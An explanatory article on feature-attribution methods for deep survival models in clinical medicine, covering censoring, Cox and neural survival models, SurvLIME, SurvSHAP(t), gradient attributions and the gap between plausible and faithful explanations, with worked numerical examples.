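# Explaining deep survival models in clinical medicine: feature attribution, clinical plausibility checks and their limits

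## Survival models, health records and what an explanation claims

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death, the return of a tumour or the failure of a machine part. It goes back to the life tables of the seventeenth century, and doctors rely on it for prognosis. Over the past decade, researchers have built survival models with deep neural networks. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) cites a catalogue of more than sixty such models.

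These networks often predict better than the older statistical models, but nobody can tell from their weights why one patient got a high risk and another a low one. Researchers therefore add a method that assigns each item in the patient's record a share of the prediction. They commonly reassure readers that the items with the largest shares are ones doctors already worry about. How much this should reassure readers depends on what the model predicts, what the record contains and what they take an explanation to be.

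### Patients who leave before the event

In an invented example, a heart clinic follows its patients for two years from diagnosis. Anna dies in month 5. Boris is alive when the clinic last sees him, before he moves abroad in month 9. Clara is still alive when the study closes in month 24. The clinic knows Anna's survival time but has only lower bounds for Boris's and Clara's. Statisticians call these two survival times censored.

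Survival models learn from all three patients. Anna contributes the probability density that the model assigns to a death in month 5, while Boris and Clara each contribute the probability that the model assigns to being alive beyond their last contact. Training adjusts the model to make the product of these contributions as large as possible. Dropping Boris and Clara would give an average survival of five months, although most of the group lived longer. Entering month 9 as the date of Boris's death would record a death that was never observed.

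The procedure assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, the time at which someone leaves is unrelated to the time at which they would have died. This is often doubtful in hospital data. *DySurv* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) counts discharge from intensive care as censoring, and only about one in ten patients in its data died. But doctors discharge people who are getting better, so unless the record captures what the doctors saw, the censored patients differ in their risk of death from patients with the same recorded features who stayed.

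### Hazard, survival and the Cox model

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among those who have not yet had it. Because h(t) is a rate, it can exceed 1. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard integrated from time 0 to t.

The three are versions of the same information. The hazard is the speed at which S falls, relative to the height it still has, so h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t), which is the same as the negative slope of log S(t). Adding up both sides from zero to t, and remembering that S(0) = 1, gives H(t) = −log S(t), or

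S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

With a constant hazard of 0.1 per month, the cumulative hazard after a year is 1.2 and the chance of being alive is exp(−1.2), about 30%. Half the patients have died after roughly seven months. A model may output the hazard, the cumulative hazard or the survival probability, and the user can compute the others from it. An explanation has to be for one of these outputs, and because survival depends exponentially on the cumulative hazard, a feature's share of the hazard is not its share of the survival probability.

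The standard model in medicine, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972, works on the hazard. In the notation of Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel (2019), in *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression*, slightly spelled out, it has the form

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ).

Here x₁ to xₚ are the patient's features, such as age or serum albumin, and the β's are coefficients estimated from the data. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the same for all patients, and the model does not specify its shape.

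Now compare two patients who are alike in everything except that the second has one unit more of feature j. Divide the second hazard by the first. The baseline cancels, every term for a feature they share cancels, and what remains is

h(t | second patient) / h(t | first patient) = exp(βⱼ).

If the coefficient for albumin is −0.7 per gram per decilitre, the hazard ratio for a one-gram increase is exp(−0.7), or about 0.5, so a patient with one gram more per decilitre has about half the hazard of an otherwise identical patient. The baseline hazard, which is the only part of the model that changes with time, cancels out of this ratio. The model therefore assumes that the ratio is the same on the first day and two years later, which is called the proportional hazards assumption. This assumption also makes the model easy to fit. At each death, the fitting procedure computes the probability that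 this patient, among all those still under observation, would be the one to die, and the unknown baseline cancels there too.

Cox coefficients are harder to interpret than they look. Each one describes how a feature relates to the hazard only when the other features are held fixed. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024) reports that critics have questioned the simple interpretation of hazard ratios even when all of the Cox model's assumptions hold. For example, a drug's hazard ratio can change when the analyst adds another risk factor to the model, even one that had no influence on who received the drug. Still, the Cox model is the standard that explanations of neural networks try to match, because each feature has its own term and the terms add up to the patient's log hazard relative to the baseline.

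### Five networks and what they output

*DeepSurv* (Katzman, Shaham and colleagues, 2016) stays closest to the Cox model. It replaces the weighted sum in the exponent with a neural network and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. The network outputs one number per patient, the log of the hazard relative to the baseline, and combining this number with an estimate of the baseline hazard gives a survival curve. Hazards remain proportional, so the hazard ratio between two patients is still constant over time. But features no longer have coefficients, because the effect of an extra gram of albumin may depend on the patient's age and kidney function.

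Cox-Time, the model of Kvamme and colleagues, also drops the proportional hazards assumption. It feeds time into the network as another feature, so the exponent becomes g(t, x) and the hazard ratio between two patients can change over time. Langbein and colleagues simulate a case where this matters, a treatment that protects patients at first and harms them later, as an effective but highly invasive therapy might. A single hazard ratio would average the two phases and describe neither. Cox-Time outputs a relative risk for each time point, which again yields a survival curve once the baseline hazard has been estimated.

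*DeepHit* (Lee, Zame and colleagues) has no baseline hazard and nothing that corresponds to a hazard ratio. It divides time into steps, such as months, and the network's last layer outputs a probability for each event at each step. One output might be the probability of death from breast cancer in month 14, and another the probability of death from heart disease in the same month. The outputs sum to 1, and adding up those for one event through a given date gives the probability that the event has occurred by then.

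The same group then extended DeepHit to patients with repeated visits. *Dynamic-DeepHit* (Lee, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2019) used yearly follow-ups of 5,883 adults from the UK Cystic Fibrosis Registry. Its network processes a patient's visits in order and gives each past visit a weight, a method called attention. It outputs the same kind of table as DeepHit, conditional on the patient being alive at the last visit, and updates the table with each new measurement.

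DySurv, the intensive care model, outputs the risk of death for each of ten days. It first compresses the patient's record into a short list of numbers, and the survival prediction uses only this list. During training, a second part of the network tries to rebuild the record from the list, which helps the list retain the main patterns in the data. The list doesn't contain age or blood pressure as separate values, so an explanation in terms of these variables has to trace the prediction back through the compression.

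Researchers mostly evaluate these models with two scores. The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs whose order of events the model predicts correctly. Anna is comparable with both Boris and Clara because they outlived her, but Boris and Clara are not comparable with each other because nobody knows which of them died first. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of being alive at a chosen time and the actual outcome (1 for alive, 0 for dead), weighted to account for censored patients.

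The C-index and the Brier score can favour different models. On data from 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients, Kvamme and colleagues measured a C-index of 0.642 for DeepHit and 0.598 for the ordinary Cox model, where 0.5 is chance. But DeepHit had the worse Brier score averaged over the follow-up period, at 0.223 against 0.217. They attribute this to having tuned DeepHit for ranking, which made its predicted probabilities less accurate.

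Neither score shows how a model arrived at its predictions. Katzman and colleagues simulated patients with ten features, only two of which affected risk, both linearly. DeepSurv and the Cox model both reached a C-index of 0.77, but the mean squared error between predicted and true risks was 0.13 for DeepSurv and 20.2 for Cox. The C-index depends only on the order of the patients, so shifting or stretching all the risk scores together doesn't change it.

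### What a health record holds

Electronic health records are a by-product of care rather than clean measurements taken on a schedule, which makes survival models harder to explain. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) divides their contents into structured data, such as demographics, diagnoses and procedures, and unstructured data, such as physicians' notes and images. Survival models mostly use the structured data. For one of its two intensive-care databases, DySurv uses 33 fixed features per stay and 65 that vary over time.

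Health records contain measurements taken at irregular times. A registry patient may have one visit a year, while an intensive care monitor records a heart rate every few minutes, and a blood test result exists only if someone ordered the test. Dynamic-DeepHit takes as input the measured values, a marker for each missing value and the time between visits. Mesinovic and colleagues put the measurements on an hourly grid and fill each gap with the patient's last known value. If there is no earlier value, they use the next measurement, so the model receives a value for an hour before anyone had measured it. They acknowledge that filling gaps can bias the model if the gaps are associated with the outcome.

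Gaps in a health record often carry information. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a lactate test, which shows whether the tissues are short of oxygen, and repeats it two hours later, but doesn't order one for a patient who raises no suspicion. The presence or number of lactate values therefore carries information about how worried the staff were, whatever the results.

Laboratory values are also correlated. When the kidneys fail, creatinine and urea both rise, and a network can predict about equally well from either or both. Two networks that predict nearly the same risk for every patient may therefore depend on different blood tests. A doctor told that "creatinine drove this prediction" will probably think of the kidneys, and rightly so, but the statement is about the model, which may have used urea.

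Hospitals enter many diagnosis codes to get paid by an insurer or a health service. A code can stand for a disease the patient has, one the doctor wanted to rule out, or an old problem that a clerk copied from the previous admission. Patients who see more doctors also collect more codes. A code that improves a network's predictions may therefore reflect how the record was made rather than the patient's illness.

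### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations of such models are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. These explanations are local because they concern a single patient. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole group, and researchers often produce one by averaging the size of each feature's attribution over many patients and ranking the features by the result. A feature that is decisive for three patients in a hundred and irrelevant to the rest will rank low, even though a doctor treating one of the three would want to know about it.

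Other methods are global, meaning they explain the model's behaviour across all patients instead of its prediction for one. For DySurv, Mesinovic and colleagues used permutation importance, which shuffles a single feature's values among the patients and measures how much worse the predictions become. They judged the ten features with the largest effect to be in line with clinical literature and practice.

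Permutation importance is a post-hoc method, as are most attribution methods, including those that use Shapley values from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. The analyst trains the model first, then explains it with a separate procedure that may get it wrong. The alternative is a model simple enough for people to read directly, such as a Cox model with eight features or a short decision tree. The usual objection is that such models predict less well, but how much less varies a good deal. On one of the four medical data sets that Kvamme and colleagues used to compare models, the linear Cox model had a C-index of 0.790 and the best neural network 0.793.

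Researchers can disagree about whether a network counts as a readable model. The attention weights in Dynamic-DeepHit look like a built-in explanation, since they are part of the computation and show how heavily each past visit counted. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) advises against taking built-in explanations on trust and recommends holding them to the same tests as post-hoc ones. The paper is about language-processing models, where researchers had presented attention as inherently interpretable until several experiments cast doubt on it.

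### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, which applies equally to medicine. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, which in a clinical setting depends on how well it fits what clinicians or the medical literature already hold. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration give the example of a heart-disease model whose explanation ranks high blood pressure and cholesterol at the top. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model used to reach its prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explicitly separates the two by defining plausibility as being convincing whether or not the interpretation is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

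An explanation can be clinically plausible and still misdescribe the model. In an invented example, a network gives a 74-year-old man in intensive care with pneumonia a 40% risk of dying within ten days. The explanation lists a high lactate level, low blood pressure and his age, which any intensive-care doctor would find plausible. But the network relies mainly on how many lactate tests the staff ordered overnight, a count that is also in the record, and hardly at all on the lactate level. Staff at the hospital that supplied the training data repeated the test for patients who worried them, so the count and the level rose together. The explanation method can attribute the effect of one feature to another that is correlated with it, and here it credited the level.

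We can check this by editing the input. If we set Henrik's lactate to normal and leave the test count unchanged, the predicted risk stays near 40%. If we restore the lactate and set the count to one, the risk drops to 15%. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. If the hospital starts testing every patient every two hours, the network will begin to predict a high risk of death for people with mild pneumonia, and no one could have foreseen this from the explanation.

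Conversely, an explanation that ranked "number of lactate tests" first would have been faithful and the more useful of the two, though many doctors would have found it odd.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the person relying on it believes it reflects the model's reasoning. The papers they fault for this confusion include the one in which Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a popular attribution method built on Shapley values. They also think tests of faithfulness should exclude human opinions of an explanation's quality, because those opinions measure plausibility.

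Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition, and Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers test it using a few assumptions, often unstated. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. This is doubtful in medicine because laboratory tests can be correlated. A network that uses creatinine and one that uses urea can agree on nearly every patient, yet they should be explained differently. Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly about similar patients who get similar predictions, so the explanations for those patients should also be similar.

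Most experiments on hospital records rely on the assumption that some features matter more to the model than others and that each contributes independently. If so, one can test an explanation by erasing the features it ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and it often fails in a medical network. The effect of a potassium value may depend on whether the patient takes a particular drug, and then neither feature has a contribution independent of the other.

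An explanation is shorter than the model it describes, so it must leave something out and will always be wrong for some patient. Jin and colleagues conclude that any simple explanation of a complex model is inherently unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, but they prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of the input. An attribution method might describe a network well for most patients in intensive care but badly for those on dialysis, and a hospital could still use the method if it knew for which patients the explanations were unreliable.

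## How a survival prediction is divided among features

A survival network predicts a whole curve for each patient, but an attribution method divides only one number at a time among the features. The analyst therefore has to choose a number first, and the attribution can be faithful only to that number. The simplest case is a record from a single point in time, such as a patient's values on admission to hospital.

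### The number to explain

Suppose a feature doubles the hazard of a patient who would otherwise have a constant hazard of 0.1 per month. On the log-hazard scale, it adds log 2, about 0.69, at every moment. On the survival curve, it lowers her chance of being alive after one month from 90.5% to 81.9%, and after a year from 30.1% to 9.1%. It cuts her median survival time, the point at which the curve reaches one half, from 6.9 months to 3.5. An attribution method can therefore report the same effect as 0.69, as 8.6 or 21 percentage points, or as three and a half months.

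The log-hazard suits networks built on the Cox model, because the terms of a Cox model add up on that scale. But few clinicians think in log-hazards, and DeepHit outputs event probabilities instead. Survival probabilities are easier to understand, but they differ by date, so the analyst can either fix a horizon, such as one year, or explain every date and get a curve for each feature. The median survival time is a single number in months, but it exists only if the predicted survival curve falls to one half within the follow-up, which it does not for a patient with an 80% chance of outliving the study.

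*DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026), a method for repeated measurements, mainly explains the restricted survival time, the expected time alive up to a chosen horizon. This equals the area under the survival curve up to that horizon, so it always exists. In the example, the feature removes 2.4 of the 7.0 months the patient could expect to live out of the first twelve. If patients can die of several causes, an analyst can instead explain the cumulative incidence, the probability that death from one particular cause has occurred by time t. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) divides this probability among the features separately for each cause.

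### SurvLIME: a Cox model around one patient

A Cox model is readable because it has one coefficient per feature. Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME*, use this by fitting a Cox model to a network's predictions instead of to patients' outcomes, and only in the neighbourhood of the patient they want to explain. The idea comes from LIME, an older method that fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs around a single case. SurvLIME has five steps:

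1. Estimate a baseline cumulative hazard H₀(t) from the training data without using any features. At each death time, the estimator adds the number of deaths divided by the number of patients still under observation.
2. Invent 999 patients by drawing random points from a ball of radius 0.5 around the real patient's feature values. The real patient is the thousandth.
3. Run all of them through the network and store the predicted cumulative hazard at each time step.
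4. Give each invented patient a weight of 1 − √(d/r), where d is the distance from the real patient and r is the radius. The weight falls from 1 at the patient to 0 at the edge of the ball.
5. Find the coefficients b for which a Cox model comes closest to the thousand predicted curves.

The last step minimises

Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼ² · ( ln Hⱼ(xₖ) − ln H₀ⱼ − b·xₖ )² · (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ),

where k runs over the invented patients and j over the time steps. The bracket is the gap between the network's log cumulative hazard and that of the Cox model. Kovalev and colleagues work with logarithms because the Cox model's log cumulative hazard is linear in b. The whole expression is then convex, and a standard solver can find its minimum.

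A difference between the logarithms of two cumulative hazards is not the same as the difference between the hazards themselves, so the fit includes the correction factor v = H / ln H, where H is the cumulative hazard. This factor is undefined when H is exactly 1 and very large in magnitude when H is close to 1. Because a cumulative hazard of 1 corresponds to a survival probability of about 37%, time steps at which the network predicts a probability near that value can dominate the fit.

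The output is one coefficient per feature. In *SurvSHAP(t)*, Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022) rank a patient's features by the absolute size of each coefficient times the patient's value, since the coefficients alone depend on the units. The product still depends on where the scale has its zero. For a temperature of 39 °C, the product is 39 times the coefficient per degree Celsius. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 102.2 and the coefficient is divided by 1.8, so the product is 46% larger even though the model is the same.

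The radius has a similar problem, because half a unit is a tiny change in age and a large one in creatinine. The neighbourhood makes sense only if the analyst first puts all features on a common scale. In their 2024 review, Langbein and colleagues note that Kovalev and colleagues do not justify their choice of radius or weighting function, and that the explanation depends heavily on both and on the random sample.

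SurvLIME also inherits the proportional hazards assumption, so a treatment whose effect reverses over time gets a single coefficient. Utkin and colleagues (2023) point out in *SurvBeX* that proportional hazards can fail even in a small neighbourhood of one patient. They replace the local Cox model with the Beran estimator, which builds a survival curve by giving more weight to patients similar to the one being explained.

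### Shapley values and SurvSHAP(t)

SurvSHAP(t) uses Shapley values to explain the network's predictions without needing a simpler model in its place. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players.

The Shapley value of a feature, such as albumin, is its average contribution to a patient's survival prediction over all orders in which the patient's feature values can be added. In each order, the estimate starts at the average prediction for the reference patients, changes as values are added, and ends at the model's prediction for this patient. Albumin's contribution in that order is the change in the estimate when its value is added. The contribution may differ between orders, because albumin may matter more or less once the patient's age is known.

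To compute the guess for a half-open record, the analyst takes the patient's own values for the open features and fills in the others from each reference patient in turn. The network makes a prediction for every one of these hybrids, and the guess is their average. (This ignores correlations between features, which are common in hospital data.) Write v(t, M) for the guess about time t when the features in the set M are open. The Shapley value of feature j is then

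φⱼ(t) = Σ_M [ |M|! · (p − |M| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(t, M ∪ {j}) − v(t, M) ].

The sum runs over all sets M that leave out feature j, |M| is the number of features in M, and p is the total number of features. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in M come before j. With three features, j comes first in a third of the orderings and last in another third. Each of the other two features is the only one before j in a sixth of the orderings.

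*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that this formula is the only one that satisfies three conditions. Local accuracy requires the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Missingness requires an absent feature to get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are included. The theorem is a strong argument for Shapley values once the analyst has chosen the value function v, but it does not determine how to fill in the features that are left out.

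Krzyziński and colleagues put the predicted survival probability S(t) in place of the team's winnings and repeat the division at each time at which a patient in the training data had the event. Each feature thus gets a curve instead of a number, and local accuracy holds at every time:

S(t | patient) = average S(t) + φ₁(t) + φ₂(t) + … + φₚ(t).

For example, a model might give a patient a 62% chance of being alive after two years, compared with an average of 75% for the reference patients. Age could lower the prediction by 9 percentage points and albumin by 7, while the treatment raises it by 3, which accounts for the 13-point difference.

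The exact calculation requires an estimated survival curve for every subset of features. Eight features have 256 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. Krzyziński and colleagues therefore propose two ways to estimate the values. The first samples some of the orders in which features can be added. The second represents each subset as a row, with ones for included features and zeros for the rest, and regresses the predicted survival curves on these rows. A row with s ones gets the weight (p − 1) / [C(p, s) · s · (p − s)], where p is the total number of features and C(p, s) is the number of ways to choose s of them. If the regression uses these weights and includes every subset, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

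They applied SurvSHAP(t) to a random survival forest, a model made of many decision trees, trained on 299 heart-failure patients from Faisalabad, Pakistan. For one patient, the curve for ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, fell over time. They interpreted this as ejection fraction becoming more important to the model over time. This doesn't imply that its effect on the hazard also grows, as a very simple model can show.

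### Two risk factors, worked through

In this example, half the reference patients have risk factor A and half have risk factor B. The two factors are independent, so a quarter of the patients have neither, a quarter only A, a quarter only B and a quarter both. The model is a plain Cox model in which A doubles the hazard and B triples it at all times. The patient whose prediction we want to explain has both factors, so her hazard is six times the baseline.

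Take a date at which the baseline cumulative hazard is 0.1. Multiplying it by 1, 2, 3 or 6 and applying S = exp(−H) gives the four possible predictions:

- neither factor: exp(−0.1) = 0.9048
- only A: exp(−0.2) = 0.8187
- only B: exp(−0.3) = 0.7408
- both: exp(−0.6) = 0.5488

If we don't know whether the patient has A or B, the guess is the average of all four predictions, 0.7533. If we know only that the patient has A, we average over B, which gives (0.8187 + 0.5488) / 2 = 0.6838. If we know only that the patient has B, we average over A, which gives (0.7408 + 0.5488) / 2 = 0.6448. If we know that the patient has both, the guess is 0.5488.

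Features A and B can be added in two orders. Adding A first lowers the prediction from the average of 0.7533 to 0.6838, a drop of 0.0695. Adding A after B lowers it from 0.6448 to 0.5488, a drop of 0.0960. A's attribution is the average of these two drops, 0.083. For B, the drops are 0.1085 and 0.1350, which average 0.122. Before rounding, the two attributions add up to 0.2045, the difference between the average prediction and the patient's.

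The same steps for two later dates give the following figures.

| Baseline cumulative hazard | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.753 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Prediction for the patient | 0.549 | 0.165 | 0.002 |
| Drop from A if it comes first | 0.070 | 0.108 | 0.070 |
| Drop from A if it comes after B | 0.096 | 0.121 | 0.024 |
| Attribution to A | −0.083 | −0.114 | −0.047 |
| Attribution to B | −0.122 | −0.186 | −0.090 |
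| A's share of the total | 40% | 38% | 34% |

The calculation is shorter on the log-hazard scale, where having A adds log 2 = 0.693. When A is hidden, the average addition is half that, so revealing that a patient has A adds 0.347, whether or not B has been revealed. Revealing B adds half of log 3, which is 0.549. The baseline hazard cancels out of every difference, so these attributions are the same at every time.

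The attributions to survival change over time, although the effects of A and B do not, because of the shape of the survival curve. At the start everyone is alive, so no feature can make a difference. Late in the follow-up, nearly everyone with this risk profile is dead and few reference patients are still alive, so there is little difference in survival to divide among the features. In between, the attribution curves for A and B dip and then return towards zero. If A's curve shrinks after some years, that gives a doctor no reason to think that A has become less dangerous. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) reports similar, roughly parabolic attribution curves for simulated patients whose risk factors had constant effects.

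The example model contains no interaction between A and B, yet on the survival scale the drop from A depends on whether A comes before or after B. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that a plain Cox model with independent features shows interactions on both the hazard and the survival scale. In the example, the patient's hazard is 6 times the baseline and the average is 3 times. A adds 1 times the baseline hazard if it comes first and 1.5 times if it comes after B.

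The log-hazard is therefore the better scale for checking whether an effect changes with time, but it can still mislead. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues show that when features are independent, decomposing the log-hazard correctly separates constant from changing effects if the model is linear in the features and their products, or has no interactions. In other models, if the interaction between age and treatment changes with time, for example, their separate effects can appear to change too.

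### Median-SHAP: which patient to compare with

Shapley attributions add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. In *Explainable AI for survival analysis*, Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022) call this average the anchor point and argue that it is a poor choice for survival times. Survival times have a long right tail because some patients outlive the others by many years.

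Suppose a model predicts 1, 2, 2, 3 and 22 years for five reference patients. The mean is 6 years and the median is 2. A new patient is predicted to live 4 years, longer than four of the five, but her attributions add up to −2 years when measured from the mean, so the features that appear to shorten her life outweigh the rest. If the median is the baseline instead, her attributions add up to +2 years.

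Median-SHAP keeps the Shapley formula, but when only some of the patient's features are known, it estimates the prediction as the median of the hybrid predictions instead of their mean. With a constant baseline hazard of 0.1 per year, the four groups in the two-factor example have predicted median survival times of 6.9, 3.5, 2.3 and 1.2 years. For our patient, ordinary Shapley values attribute a loss of 0.87 years to A and 1.44 years to B, while Median-SHAP attributes losses of 0.58 and 1.16 years.

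Ter-Minassian and colleagues see it as an advantage that the anchor is a real person rather than an artificial average. In a study of 500 heart-attack patients, the patient with the median prediction is 59 years old, with a body mass index of 29.3, a heart rate of 117 and congestive heart failure. They advise reading each attribution as a comparison with this patient. But the formula uses only the median prediction, not this patient's age or heart rate. A much older patient without heart failure could have nearly the same predicted survival and would make a very different comparison.

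Langbein and colleagues raise two further objections in their 2024 review. Median-SHAP works only for models that output a survival time, which are rare in practice, and they write that it loses local accuracy. The second objection depends on how local accuracy is defined. The Shapley formula makes the shares add up for any choice of v, and for median-SHAP they add up to the prediction minus the median prediction. The method does lose linearity, because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians. If a hospital averages the predictions of two networks, it therefore cannot explain the averaged prediction by averaging their median-SHAP attributions.

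### Gradient methods

A neural network is differentiable, so the analyst can compute how steeply its output rises or falls with each input. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features at once, so methods based on these slopes take much less computation than trying out sets of features. In the 2025 paper, Langbein and colleagues adapted these methods to survival networks by applying them separately at each time point. Here f(t | x) denotes the chosen output at time t, such as the survival probability.

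**Grad(t)** is the slope ∂f(t | x) / ∂xⱼ. It measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in feature j, but it is not an attribution because the slopes do not sum to a meaningful total. A variant, SG(t), smooths out sudden jumps by averaging the slopes over copies of the patient's data with random noise added.

**Gradient×Input** multiplies the slope by the patient's value, xⱼ · ∂f(t | x) / ∂xⱼ. The products are meant to add up to the prediction, and they do when the function is a straight line through zero, but a survival curve is far from that.

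**IntGrad(t)** is the survival version of Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for networks in general. It compares the patient x with a baseline x̃, moves in a straight line from one to the other, and collects the slopes on the way:

(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(t | x̃ + α(x − x̃)) / ∂xⱼ ] dα.

The attributions add up to f(t | x) − f(t | x̃) by the chain rule. Software approximates the integral with a sum, typically of 20 to 300 steps according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

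**GradSHAP(t)** draws many baselines at random from the reference patients and averages the IntGrad(t) attributions. Like Shapley values, the averaged attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. They approximate the output of SurvSHAP(t).

The patient with A and B shows how much the methods differ. At a baseline cumulative hazard of 0.1, her predicted survival is 0.549.

| Method | A | B | Sum |
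|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | −0.228 | −0.362 | −0.590 |
| IntGrad(t), baseline without A or B | −0.138 | −0.218 | −0.356 |
| IntGrad(t), baseline is the average patient | −0.090 | −0.143 | −0.234 |
| GradSHAP(t) | −0.082 | −0.122 | −0.204 |
| SurvSHAP(t) | −0.083 | −0.122 | −0.204 |

The Gradient×Input attributions should add up to 0.549, but their sum is not positive. Both IntGrad(t) rows are correct for their respective baselines. GradSHAP(t) comes very close to the exact Shapley values, although its calculation uses artificial patients who have, for example, 40% of risk factor A.

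The baseline therefore matters as much as the method. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives a network output close to zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. Survival models have no obvious equivalent, since every patient's survival curve starts at 1. In the 2025 paper, Langbein and colleagues warn against setting laboratory values to zero, because a zero has its own medical meaning and does not indicate a missing value.

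Potassium, for example, has a normal blood concentration of around 4 millimoles per litre, and nobody lives with a concentration of zero. The network had no training data for most of the points on the straight line from 0 to 4.1, but its outputs there still affect the attribution. A patient with normal potassium can get a large attribution because 4.1 is far from zero. Gradient×Input has the same weakness, since its reference point is always zero. Many analysts rescale laboratory values before training so that zero stands for the mean, which makes the zero baseline the average patient.

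*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) chooses the average patient as the baseline for a prostate cancer model, on the grounds that a patient whose features contain no information makes little sense. But the average patient may not exist either. If a ward treats people with healthy kidneys and people on dialysis, the mean creatinine lies between the two groups and may match no actual patient. The prediction for the average patient also differs from the average prediction. In the two-factor example, the first is 0.783 and the second is 0.753.

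*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines an ideal baseline as a version of the same patient that gets a neutral prediction with as few features changed as possible. Unchanged features get an attribution of zero. This baseline avoids impossible laboratory values, but whoever constructs it decides in advance which features can get a nonzero attribution.

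### Rankings over a group of patients

Researchers usually publish a feature ranking alongside the explanations for individual patients. The most common method sorts features by mean absolute Shapley value, which prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling but hides the direction of the effect. SurvSHAP(t) produces a curve for each feature in each patient, so Krzyziński and colleagues first integrate its absolute value over time, ∫ |φⱼ(t)| dt. The ranking therefore also depends on the length of follow-up.

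Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, used such a ranking to simplify a model that predicts falls, using records of 245,614 patients over 50 in south-east Scotland. They trained a random survival forest on 58 features and computed mean absolute Shapley values separately for low-risk and high-risk groups. Twenty-two features fell below their threshold in both groups. Removing these from a Cox model changed its C-index by only 0.001, so the ranking was a good guide to which features could be left out of the Cox model.

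They removed visual impairment, among other features, and suspect that it scored low because few records mention it. Anti-inflammatory painkillers contributed little in the high-risk group but clearly in the low-risk group. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, mostly lowered the predicted risk for patients under 65 and raised it for older ones. A single ranking of absolute values cannot show this difference.

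Permutation importance, which Mesinovic and colleagues used for DySurv, instead ranks features by how much the model's error increases when their values are shuffled. The form of the result depends on the error measure, as the 2024 review by Langbein and colleagues explains. The Brier score can be computed at each time point, so it gives each feature a curve of importance over time, while the C-index gives a single number.

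Permutation importance and mean absolute Shapley values can rank features differently even when both are computed correctly, because only permutation importance uses the patients' actual outcomes. Suppose a network has learned a chance pattern in the training data and raises the predicted risk of everyone admitted on a Tuesday. The day of admission then gets a high Shapley ranking because it changes many predictions. On new patients, shuffling it makes the predictions no worse and perhaps slightly better, so its permutation importance is zero or negative. The Shapley ranking better reflects how the network computes its predictions, while permutation importance shows that the day of admission does not improve them.

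A third method, leave-one-covariate-out, trains a new model without the feature and compares its error with the original model's. It suits a hospital that wants to know whether it can stop ordering a blood test, but it does not show what the existing network uses, because a new model trained without creatinine may rely on urea instead and predict just as well.

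## What the mathematics says attributions cannot show

Researchers have proved that attributions, even when computed exactly, lack some of the information a doctor might want from them. The proofs concern the scale of the prediction, correlated features, and what a network would predict if a patient's values were different.

### Interactions that come from the scale

On the survival scale, the two-factor Cox model above showed an interaction between A and B that the model does not contain. SurvFD, a method that Langbein and colleagues introduced in February 2026, puts a number on this discrepancy. It splits a prediction into a term for each feature alone, a term for each pair, and so on for larger groups. With v for the average prediction when only the listed features are known, the term for a pair is

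f(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nothing).

At the first of the three dates, this gives 0.5488 − 0.6838 − 0.6448 + 0.7533, or −0.026. Ordinary Shapley values divide the pair term equally between the two features, so the −0.083 for A is −0.070 for A alone plus half of −0.026. SurvSHAP-IQ, the estimator that accompanies SurvFD, reports the pair term separately.

At the three dates in the earlier table, the pair term is −0.026, −0.012 and +0.046. The two factors seem to reinforce each other early in follow-up and overlap late, and at some date in between they do not interact. But on the log-hazard scale, the pair term is zero at every date.

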